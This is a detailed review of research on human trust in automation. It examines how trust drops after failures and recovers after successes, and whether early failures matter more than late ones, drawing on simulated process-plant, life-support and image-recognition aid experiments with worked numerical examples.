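# Timing of failures and the asymmetry of trust loss and recovery in automation

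## Trust, reliance and three senses of asymmetry

Researchers who study trust in automation examine how people come to depend on machines that select information, make decisions or control processes for them, and how that dependence changes when the machines fail. Two claims recur in this research: that people lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, and that a failure in the first few encounters does more damage than the same failure later. Experiments support the claim about speed much better than the claim about timing, partly because researchers have measured trust in ways that can give opposite answers about timing.

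Suppose Ines and Tom use the same program to process expense claims, and each gives it twenty batches. It gets one batch wrong for each of them, the second for Ines and the nineteenth for Tom. One could argue that Ines should end up trusting the program less, because she had seen only one success before it failed, or that Tom should, because his failure is more recent and he has seen only one correct batch since. One could also argue that they should trust it equally. Both have seen nineteen successes and one failure, so an unbiased learner (an idealised user who updates an estimate of reliability by the rules of probability, weighing successes and failures equally) would finish with the same estimate in either case, as long as the program itself isn't getting better or worse.

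Relying on automation too much and relying on it too little both cause harm. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of automation that would have helped "disuse". Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. It would also be disuse, on a smaller scale, if one bad batch in week one put Ines off a program that works 95% of the time.

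### What the words mean

Trust, in a definition adapted from Lee and See, is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that without the uncertainty or the risk, what remains is certainty and control. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish trust from confidence: someone with little to lose from an error may feel confident in a system without trusting it with anything that matters. This is a standing concern about laboratory studies, where participants usually lose very little from a wrong recommendation.

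Reliance is what the person does, such as following advice, leaving the system in control, delegating a task or skipping a check. Reliability is the share of trials or tasks that the system performs correctly. For Ines and Tom, it is 19 out of 20.

*The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes two ways researchers have studied unreliable systems. Some studies give the system a constant error rate and average the results over a whole session. Others introduce a distinct fault, often a drastic one, and measure trust before and after it. Averaging over a session discards the order of events, so a study can provide evidence about timing only if it tracks trust around particular failures or at least varies when they occur.

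Trust and reliance usually change together, but not always. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude; trust shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they trust little. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, found that students relied heavily on AI systems they described as weak at mathematics and liable to make things up. They thought more highly of human experts but turned to them less, partly because AI may be the only help available at two in the morning. A new mistake might well lower such a student's trust further without reducing reliance, since there would still be no human tutor available at that hour.

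### Three claims about loss and recovery

"Trust is hard to build and easy to lose" combines at least three claims, which a simple example with invented numbers can separate. Suppose Ines's trust is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and every success adds 2 points while every failure subtracts 20.

The rule contains a *loss-gain asymmetry*, meaning that one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it. The asymmetry is in the trust step, the change in rated trust from just before a single success or failure to just after it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports such an asymmetry in people using an automated image-recognition aid and traces the finding to experiments of the early 1990s.

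*Slow recovery* means that trust takes longer to recover than it took to fall. Under Ines's rule, this follows from the unequal steps, since she needs ten good batches to make up for one bad one. In practice, recovery could also be slow for a reason unrelated to step size. Someone who stops using a system after a failure sees no further successes, so their reliance can stay low even though each success would have raised their trust.

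In *incomplete recovery*, trust never returns to its earlier level, however well the system performs. Ines's rule doesn't produce this, because ten good batches bring her trust back to exactly where it was. Incomplete recovery requires some other change. For example, successes might count for less after a failure than before it, or trust might have a new, lower ceiling. An experiment that ends five trials after a failure can't distinguish incomplete recovery from a slow recovery that hasn't finished.

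In Lewis and colleagues' account of how trust develops, restored trust may stay below its old level. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) offers related evidence from people who used automation before, during and after a period of low reliability. Their trust typically rose less after that period than it had at first, which the paper attributes to their now knowing that the automation could make mistakes. A smaller rise does not by itself show that recovery was incomplete, because trust could rise by 30 points, fall by 15 and then regain all 15. A lasting drop would not prove that anyone was being unreasonable either, since a person who had assumed the system was perfect would have learned that it was not.

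Even a strong loss-gain asymmetry doesn't determine whether trust rises or falls over a long run, because that also depends on how often the system fails. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) used a computer model with simulated people, in which each failure carried 1.5 times the weight of a success. When the robot was 90% reliable, the total trust lost was only 0.13 of the total gained. Weighting the number of failures and successes gives about 0.17 (one failure at 1.5 against nine successes), so the rarity of failures explains most of the low ratio. It doesn't explain the result at 30% reliability, where the same calculation gives 3.5 but the model produced 0.53. Something else in the model must have reduced the losses. These figures show why the effect of a single failure or success shouldn't be inferred from the totals, or the totals from a single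 effect, but they aren't evidence of how real people behave.

None of these three claims is about *when* a failure happens. The early-failure effect is a separate claim, that a failure near the start of use does more damage than the same failure later. Ines's rule illustrates the difference. If she and Tom both start at 60 and follow the rule, Ines, who has an early failure, goes up to 62, drops to 42, and climbs back to 78. Tom, whose failure comes late, climbs to 96, drops to 76, and also ends at 78. Failures weigh ten times as much as successes under this rule, but their timing doesn't affect the final score. So even an experiment that convincingly demonstrates fast loss doesn't show that early failures are worse.

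The early-failure effect is also opposed by the recency effect, in which a rating given at the end tends to reflect the last events most. The recency effect would make Tom the less trusting of the two. Freel and colleagues cite robot studies that support each effect. In one, a failure at the end of a task hurt trust most, while in another, severe errors at the beginning did.

### How researchers measure trust

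Kohn and colleagues found that researchers use thirty different measures of trust in automation, including questionnaires, records of behaviour and physiological signals such as heart rate. Four kinds of measure matter most for questions of timing.

The most direct way to measure changes in trust is to ask for a rating after every trial. Yang, Schemanske and Searle had participants mark a line from no trust at all to complete trust each time they learned whether their answer was right, then subtracted each rating from the next to get the trust step. Asking people only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same interrupts the task less.

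Researchers can also average such ratings over the whole run. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) calls this average the "area under the trust curve" and concludes that it captures a person's trust across the whole experience better than a questionnaire at the end.

Researchers have traditionally measured trust with a questionnaire at the end. The most popular published one has twelve items, too many to give after every trial, so researchers usually give it at the end of a block or of the experiment. The score records trust only at that moment, so two people can get the same score even if their trust changed in very different ways beforehand.

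Behaviour is the remaining option. An experimenter can record how often people follow advice, hand over a task, step in, or check the system's work. Where the task is to estimate a quantity, there is a finer measure called the weight of advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, write as

(B − A) / (R − A)

where A is the person's first estimate, R the system's recommendation and B the person's revised estimate. Someone who guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored it, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright.

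The choice among these can decide the result. The next example uses Ines and Tom and the same invented rule, but each of them now checks a batch by hand whenever their trust before that batch is below 70.

| Measure | Ines (failure on batch 2) | Tom (failure on batch 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust step at the failure | −20 | −20 |
| Average of the ratings after each batch | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Rating after batch 20 | 78 | 78 |
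| Batches checked by hand | 16 | 5 |

Timing made no difference to the trust step or the final rating, but the early failure lowered average trust by nearly 19 points more than the late one and led to eleven extra inspections. If the final rating also had a mild recency effect, Tom would appear to be the less trusting user. Ines did trust the program less than Tom for most of the run, but her average is lower only because an early drop stays in more of the ratings. It doesn't show that the early failure affected her more strongly.

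Lewis and colleagues describe a similar result with real participants. In robot experiments, surveys after the run showed the greatest loss of trust when reliability dropped in the middle or towards the end, while ratings collected during later runs also showed an effect of early drops.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Tom's trust falls by 20 points to 76 on batch 19, but his checking doesn't change because 76 is still above his threshold. An observer who saw only his behaviour would conclude that the failure had no effect. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) notes that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy. A person who accepts an AI system's suggestion may also have reached the same answer independently, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes. Records of real conversations with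 chatbots provide even less information, since they preserve what users type next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, leave out most of their beliefs and later decisions.

Ratings seem to predict behaviour better in some settings than in others. Love and colleagues cite one study that found a strong relationship between the two and others that found large gaps. Lewis and colleagues describe a staged fire evacuation in which people followed a robot that had already guided them badly, and some did so despite having rated it a poor guide. In an earlier simulated evacuation by the researchers who ran that study, people who rated the robot as less trustworthy were less inclined to follow it.

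### When the user sees only the result

A multi-step AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a user's goal through a series of actions, such as searching for information, editing files, running code or sending messages. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The user may see only the outcome, because the steps are too many, too fast or too technical to follow, and because watching them all would use up the time that delegating was meant to save. Lee and See noted long before such agents existed that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

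This changes what counts as a failure from the user's side. An outcome failure shows in the final result of the task, whereas the agent may correct an error in an intermediate step before anyone notices. If the program in Ines's office took thirty steps per batch, it took six hundred in all, and she had twenty results to judge it by. One wrong step or a dozen might have spoiled the second batch, and she might not be able to tell which from the result alone.

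## Simulated process plants: the first measurements of trust after a fault

Much of the evidence that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly goes back to simulated factories, where researchers could choose when to introduce a fault and measure how trust changed. The operator supervises automatic controllers and can take over manually, so researchers can record reliance as well as trust.

### A pasteurisation plant with a faulty pump

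John Lee and Neville Moray published the best known of these experiments in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. Yang and colleagues report 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. After every trial the participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale. The experimenters also measured the plant's performance as total output divided by total input, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023).

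A faulty pump kept running but delivered a different amount than requested, with an average error of 15% to 35%. These figures come from Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts Lee and Moray's results to cockpits. Moray told them that the error had a constant part and a random part, so an operator could have corrected for it only roughly.

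Later accounts differ on how long the faults lasted. Yang and colleagues describe two pump faults, on trials 26 and 40, with a large drop in trust after each. Lewis and colleagues report that trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults continued from trial to trial. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation on a simulated pasteurisation plant, mentions both "transient and continuous faults" and notes that their effects spread over several trials. The accounts are consistent if one fault passed quickly and the other persisted from the trial on which it began.

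After a brief fault, trust recovers because the pump works again. But if trust rises during a persistent fault, people are regaining trust in a pump that is still malfunctioning, perhaps because they have learned to work around it.

Trust rose only mildly while the pumps worked. According to Lewis and colleagues' summary of the results, small faults had minimal effect on trust, while large ones lowered it and took longer to recover from. They also cite a finding that faults of varying size reduced trust more than large constant ones. That makes sense if operators care about whether they can compensate, because if a pump always delivers 30% too little, they can set it higher.

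### A model of trust from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. In it, trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, on the plant's performance and on any fault, and the previous trial's performance and fault count as well as the current ones. With the values that Raeth and Reising give, multiplied out and rounded, the equation is

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

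where T is trust from 1 to 10, P is performance as a percentage of the best possible, and t is the number of the trial. F is a code for the size of the fault, running from 1 for an average error of 15% to 4 for an error of 35%, and is 0 when there is no fault. The full model also has a term for random noise.

The first term is the carry-over, or inertia, of trust from one trial to the next, which means that a fault still affects trust after it has ended. If trust is one point below its usual level after one trial and nothing else affects it, it will be 0.57 points below after the next trial, 0.32 after the second, and 0.19 after the third.

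The last term partly offsets this by restoring some of the lost trust just after a fault ends. The table shows how far below its starting level the equation predicts trust will be if a fault lasts one trial and the plant's performance doesn't change.

| Trial | Small fault (15%) | Large fault (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| The trial with the fault | 0.74 | 2.96 |
| One trial later | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Two trials later | 0.07 | 0.29 |
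| Three trials later | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Four trials later | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The remaining loss of trust shrinks at the same rate in both columns, but it starts out larger after the large fault. Trust comes within a tenth of a point of its old level two trials after the small fault and four after the large one. The model therefore reproduces the finding that large faults take longer to recover from, without assuming that people respond to large and small faults in fundamentally different ways.

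Trust recovers fairly quickly in the table, with most of the loss disappearing on the first good trial. Recovery takes longer if the fault also reduces output. By the same equation, a one-trial fall of 20 percentage points in performance lowers trust by 1.24, and 36% of that loss remains a trial later, compared with 17% for the fault itself. A large fault that persists lowers trust even more, by about 3 points at once and about 4 in total by the sixth trial, after which trust barely falls further. This agrees fairly well with the six trials in Lewis and colleagues' account. The fault terms can't explain why trust then rose while the faults continued, but a gradual improvement in the plant's performance could.

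Inertia differs from a loss-gain asymmetry. The equation is linear, so a ten-point rise in performance lifts trust by as much as a ten-point fall lowers it, and the carry-over term delays falls as well as rises. Even so, in data that followed this equation, the average failure would change trust much more than the average success, because most successes come during long trouble-free stretches, when trust has already levelled off. The success just after a large one-trial fault, by contrast, would raise trust by nearly 2.5 points.

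The equation also has no early-failure effect, because it does not include the number of earlier trials. The same fault would reduce trust equally on trial 5 or trial 45. If anything, a final rating would show a recency effect, because trust would have recovered from the early fault but might not have recovered from the late one.

Raeth and Reising report Moray's explanation that the model looks back only one trial because adding performance and faults from two or three trials back didn't improve the fit. They nevertheless gave their pilot model a longer memory, on the theory that experienced pilots weigh a system's whole record. In their simulation of a mission with seven failures, the simulated pilot with the longer, more even memory lost less trust but took about 17 minutes longer to get back to 90% of full trust. No real pilots took part, so the simulation shows only what the assumption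 implies. Still, it shows that how long an early failure matters in a model depends heavily on how much history the model includes.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model neither explains nor tests why trust should be a linear combination of these quantities, and that it may apply only to the experiment that produced it. The numbers above are best read as a description of how one group of people rated one simulated plant. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed 2021 replication of Muir and Moray's 1996 study, which used a simulated pasteuriser. The replication examined how trust develops with experience and didn't test the drop after a fault.

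### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who loses trust in the automation may still keep using it, because manual control may be worse. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that the choice depends on the difference between the operator's trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in doing the job by hand. Operators tended to use the automation when their trust was higher and to take over when their self-confidence was higher.

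Suppose two operators both trust a controller at 8 out of 10, and a fault lowers their trust to 5. The operator whose self-confidence is 6 now trusts manual control more and takes over, while the one whose self-confidence is 4 leaves the controller running. The first operator should start relying on the controller again once trust rises above 6, before it has fully recovered.

Operators' choices also depended on their individual biases towards automatic or manual control. In Lee's dissertation, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and these biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In a further experiment, the model also described operators' choices under different fault conditions, and the biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In another, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it.

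Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a later mathematical model by Gao and Lee in which trust and self-confidence both have the kind of inertia found in the 1992 equation. The preference for automation in this model is trust minus self-confidence, and it also changes gradually. The rule may not hold for every system, though. Lewis and colleagues mention a later study, with a higher level of automation, that did not get similar results. In that study, trust depended on properties of the system, such as false diagnoses, while self-confidence depended on the operators' traits and experiences, including whether they had been responsible for accidents.

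### A life-support system and an aid that gives wrong diagnoses

Two decades after the pasteurisation experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, deliberately varied people's experience of failure. They used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then diagnosed the fault and, if the participant confirmed the diagnosis, carried out the repair. In this experiment, a failure is a wrong diagnosis by the aid, not a broken part.

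Participants could check each diagnosis against the raw readings, but this took effort because each reading was hidden and appeared for only ten seconds after a click. They also had two other small tasks to keep up with. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it every time.

The 88 engineering students, who had already practised for two sessions, were in four groups of 22. The aid gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The groups differed in how many correct diagnoses came before it and in whether the aid had also failed on the first fault.

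| Failure at the start? | Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Participants who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported the same experiment in a 2010 conference paper, *Misuse of automation*. The two papers give the same participants and results, so they count as one piece of evidence.

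The trust results come from the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 before each of four half-hour blocks and again at the end, with the question hidden among 17 others. In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. After the single wrong diagnosis at the end, it fell slightly below its starting level.

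In the group whose aid failed at the start, trust was still much reduced at the end of the first block, after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next two blocks, then dropped again after the second failure, but less than after the first. Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for one early failure.

Twenty is a rough figure, partly because of when trust was rated. The last rating before the second failure came after only 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came at the end of the session, after the aid had failed again. The first rating after the early failure came after five correct diagnoses, so the experiment never measured the full drop in trust.

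Whether trust recovered also depends on the comparison. People in the early-failure group returned to roughly their initial trust, but they never reached the ratings of the other group, whose trust had been rising in the meantime. The gap is not necessarily a bias, since only the early-failure group had seen the aid make a mistake.

### Checking outlasts the loss of trust

To verify a diagnosis, participants had to open certain readings, and the experimenters counted how many of these they opened for each correct diagnosis. Participants who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% on average, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The gap stayed about the same across all four blocks, even while trust was recovering. Reichenbach and colleagues infer that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

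That result is important if it holds, because it means a user can say they trust a system again and still spend extra time on it. But it rests on a difference of about five percentage points between groups that both checked nearly everything. The early-failure group also had no trouble-free block beforehand, so we can't see how anyone's checking changed after a first failure. Nor did the groups differ significantly in how long they took before acting on a diagnosis.

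People may also have kept checking for reasons other than a loss of trust. Someone who has caught a wrong diagnosis has learned that the warning about imperfect reliability was serious, and has had some practice at spotting an error. They could reasonably keep checking while rating the aid as highly as before.

Seeing the aid fail early seemed to make people less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 participants who had seen an earlier failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Among those with no earlier failure, more people followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones than after 20, although Manzey and colleagues had expected a long run of successes to make people more careless.

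People can open a reading without taking it in. Five of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. The researchers' earlier experiment with the same simulation had a similar result. After 18 correct diagnoses, 18 of 42 participants followed the aid's first wrong one, and 11 of those 18 participants had opened all the necessary readings. Those who caught the error had spent longer on each reading once it contradicted the aid. A record of clicks can therefore overstate how carefully people were checking before a first failure.

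### Why these experiments leave the question of timing open

None of this work compares an early failure with a late one while keeping the number of successes and failures the same, as the example of Ines and Tom does. In Lee and Moray's experiment the first fault came after at least 25 trials, so there was no early fault to study. The fault on trial 40 came later than the one on trial 26, but it was also the second fault, and it may have lasted a different length of time.

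Only one of Manzey and colleagues' two long-session groups experienced an early failure. Just before the final wrong diagnosis, one group had seen 20 successes and the other had seen 20 successes and a failure. Lower trust in the second group shows that the early failure had an effect, but does not show whether the same failure in the middle of the session would have had a smaller one. The smaller drop in trust after that group's second failure is also hard to interpret, because it might reflect the later timing, the aid's earlier failure, or trust already being lower.

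Comparing the groups whose first failure came after five and after 20 correct diagnoses looks more promising, but Manzey and colleagues didn't analyse trust in the short-session groups. The comparison would also have confounded the timing of the failure with the amount of experience. One failure in six diagnoses suggests a less reliable aid than one in 21, so even an unbiased learner would estimate its reliability as lower after the earlier failure. The failure at the start of the session also wasn't participants' first experience with the aid, since everyone had already practised with it while it gave only correct diagnoses.

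Both experiments also compressed into hours what would take months or years in a real control room, a limitation that Manzey and colleagues acknowledge for their own results. Both included very few failures, and no participant in the life-support experiment saw more than two. A rare failure may shock people in a way that a familiar one doesn't, so Yang and colleagues went on to measure trust steps with an aid that failed much more often.

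## Image-recognition aids: what one failure costs and one success earns

Yang and colleagues gave 75 adults a memory test that was hard enough for help to be useful. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, a distraction that made the test harder. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered.

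An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Because there were only two pictures, knowing whether their own choice was correct also let them work out whether the aid had been right. The aid was correct on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect, but not how often it failed. Those with the least reliable aid saw about 12 failures in 40 trials, whereas Lee and Moray's operators saw two faults in 50.

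The researchers grouped the trials by whether the person's first answer, the aid's recommendation and the final answer were each right, and averaged the change in trust for each combination.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average trust step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
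| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations are possible, but they require someone to change an answer after the aid has given the same one, and hardly anyone did that.

Even the smallest average loss of trust in the table is nearly twice the largest average gain. Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the aid's performance by comparing trials on which people's own answers were equally good. When both of a person's answers were wrong, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, the loss was 3.7 points and the gain was 1.2. Both differences between wrong and right recommendations were statistically significant and moderately large.

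Annoyance at being contradicted can't explain the asymmetry between trust loss and trust gain, because the asymmetry also appears when both of a person's answers were wrong. In those cases, the aid that failed had agreed with the person.

The scale could create an asymmetry, because a trust rating already at 95 can fall much further than it can rise. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this problem in a smaller experiment. Its 21 participants decided whether to pass or examine drinking glasses in a simulated factory, with only an aid's warning light to guide them. After each decision, they saw the glass's true condition and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The researchers discarded successes that came after a rating had already reached the top of the scale. One failure still lowered trust by 17% of the range of ratings a person used, while four successes in a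 row raised it by about 20%.

Frequent failures didn't seem to make each failure matter less. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of trust changes between the 70%, 80% and 90% groups, although they chose their sample size to detect large effects and could have missed a modest one. The asymmetry therefore also occurs in experiments where failures are not rare. This doesn't establish that it is a bias, especially since *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that its direction varied with how an AI expressed confidence. In one condition, baseline trust changed more after correct answers than after incorrect ones.

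These step sizes don't carry over to other settings. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot delivering materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure, also on a 100-point scale. Both steps are several times larger than those in the memory test, but the loss is only 1.7 times the gain, compared with nearly three times in the memory test. The robot also displayed a happy face after succeeding, which may have increased the gain.

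The average change in trust doesn't describe every user either. In the memory test, the standard deviation of each average loss was about as large as the loss itself, so some people's trust must have barely changed after a failure. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) divided 130 people who did a simulated surveillance task into three types, which it calls Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators.

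### When the final answer is also wrong

A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. When people's first answer was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 points if it was right.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They illustrate it with a clinical system that wrongly tells two men they don't need a colonoscopy. One man insists on having it, and doctors find and remove the growths in time. The other doesn't have it and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the second man suffers far more from it and will probably trust the system less.

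However, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of what the person did. If someone's first answer is right and the aid recommends the other picture, the final answer will be wrong only if they follow the aid. The extra 1.3 points might therefore be a reaction to giving up a correct answer rather than to the bad result. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need a task in which following bad advice sometimes turns out well.

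In a later experiment, *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 students did 60 trials of a task in which they mentally rotated an image and looked for its match among five options. Wrong recommendations again reduced trust more when the final answer was wrong, and in most cases bad advice lowered trust more than good advice raised it. Trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong first answer. In the memory test, this kind of false reassurance reduced trust less than advice that led people away from a right answer.

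*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found that people trusted an automated investment adviser more after a successful investment than after a failed one. Their average rating of its dependability was 4.91 after a success and 3.42 after a failure. Since a sound recommendation can still lose money, people who judge an adviser by its returns will sometimes trust it less because of bad luck.

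Good outcomes didn't add to the trust people gained from good advice in the same way. When people's first answer was wrong and the aid was right, their trust rose by 1.9 points if their final answer was right and 1.6 points if it was wrong, which isn't a significant difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting their mistake. A simpler explanation may be that someone who ignores good advice and gets the answer wrong learns that they should have listened, which is a reason to trust the aid more despite the bad result.

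### When the person needed the help

When the aid was right and the person finished with the right answer, trust rose more if their first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than if it had been right (1.2 points). When the aid was wrong and the person finished with the wrong answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if their first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

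Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect because people seem to judge the aid against their own performance on the same trial. They consider the effect irrational, since the aid performed equally well in both cases. But a correct recommendation is more useful to someone who would otherwise have been wrong, so that person may have some reason to give the aid more credit.

The finding also complicates Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, which treats the two as separate quantities. If people who are good at a task gain less trust in an aid each time it succeeds, their ability affects both quantities, since it also gives them more reason to be confident in themselves from the start.

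### How many failures trust can withstand

The trust steps make it possible to estimate how often an aid can fail before trust starts to decline. The table's averages come to about +1.5 for a success and −4.3 for a failure. If a share f of trials are failures, the average change in trust per trial is

1.5(1 − f) − 4.3f = 1.5 − 5.8f

This is zero when f is about 0.26. On these figures, trust drifts upwards if the aid's reliability is above about 74% and downwards if it is below. That threshold lies between the 70% and 80% reliabilities that Yang and colleagues tested.

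The next table shows the same steps applied to 40 trials. Yang and colleagues don't report how much people trusted the aid at the start, so the last column shows the starting level needed for the calculation to match people's actual final trust.

| Aid's reliability | Predicted change in trust | Actual final trust | Starting trust this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −9.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 |
| 80% | +13.6 | 73.8 | 60.2 |
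| 90% | +36.8 | 81.6 | 44.8 |

The calculation puts the groups in the right order but overestimates the differences between them. It predicts that the 90% group would finish 46 points above the 70% group, but the actual gap was 25. For the calculation to be correct, the groups would have had to start more than 20 points apart, and there's no obvious reason they would. The researchers measured the groups' general willingness to trust automation beforehand, and it was about the same.

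Constant steps are a simplification. In the 90% group, someone who starts at 60 would gain 37 points and finish at 97, near the top of the scale, but in practice trust tends to level off well before that.

The 26% is also an average over people with different needs. According to the table of trust steps, if an expert's own answers are always right and the expert never gives in to bad advice, trust rises 1.2 points after each success and falls 3.7 after each failure, so it breaks even at a failure rate of about 24%. For a novice who is always wrong at first and always follows the aid, trust rises 1.9 points and falls 4.2, breaking even at about 31%. If an aid failed 28% of the time, the expert's trust would slowly fall while the novice's rose. No real participant fits either description, but the example shows that the level of reliability needed to maintain trust may differ from person to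 person.

In an independent experiment by Yu and colleagues, each participant used four aids for 30 trials each, starting with a perfect one, followed by aids that were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, in random order. Trust declined in the 70% aid but not in the 80% aid, and people also acted on the 70% aid's recommendations less consistently as the trials went on. The researchers conclude that the threshold probably lies between 70% and 80%. That agrees well with the estimate of 74%, even though their participants had a different task and couldn't see the glasses for themselves before deciding.

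Trust in all four aids stabilised before the end of the 30 trials, with the 70% aid taking longest, at 26 trials. If each failure and each success had always changed trust by the same amount, trust in the 70% aid would have kept falling until it reached zero. Yu and colleagues found that these changes shrink as people gain experience. The average loss of trust from a failure shrank steadily over the 30 trials. The gain from a success seemed to grow at first, peaked between about trials 10 and 18, and then shrank, though only the later decline was statistically significant.

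A bigger loss from an early failure fits the early-failure effect, but it doesn't show that the damage lasts. Early successes may also raise trust faster than late ones, which would help repair an early loss. By the last five trials, average trust in the four aids matched their accuracy almost perfectly. Because the failures came at random points, the experiment didn't compare people who had failures early with people who had the same number late.

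### Aids that improve and aids that get worse

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) at Dalhousie University came closer to that comparison by changing an aid's reliability over a long session. In their experiments, participants had to identify the dominant colour in an image 300 times, each time with a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. There were two colours to choose from, so 50% reliability was no better than chance.

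Trust in the worsening aid started high and declined. Trust in the improving aid also declined, and according to the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, that trust kept falling through all 300 trials, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes.

In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and this time trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once someone has used a system with low reliability, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

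A loss-gain asymmetry can't explain these results by itself. If reliability rises steadily from 50% to 100%, it passes the break-even point of 74% about halfway through. If each failure and success changed trust by amounts similar to those in the memory test, trust should have fallen for about the first 150 trials and then recovered strongly. For the aid that started at 70%, the same calculation predicts at most a brief dip before trust rises. These predictions fit the second experiment fairly well but are badly wrong for the second half of the first experiment.

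One important difference is that people in the colour experiments got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they could judge the aid only by comparing its recommendations with their own impressions. The lab suggests that people whose aid was very poor at first soon decided its advice wasn't worth considering, and so never noticed it improving.

People may also have mistaken their own errors for the aid's. Suppose someone identifies the right colour 70% of the time and counts every disagreement as a failure of the aid. Even a perfect aid would then appear to fail on 30% of trials, which is above the break-even rate. This could explain why trust kept falling after the aid became perfect. But trust in the aid that began at 70% should then have fallen too, and it rose, so this can't be the whole explanation.

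### Reliance and feedback in the follow-up experiments

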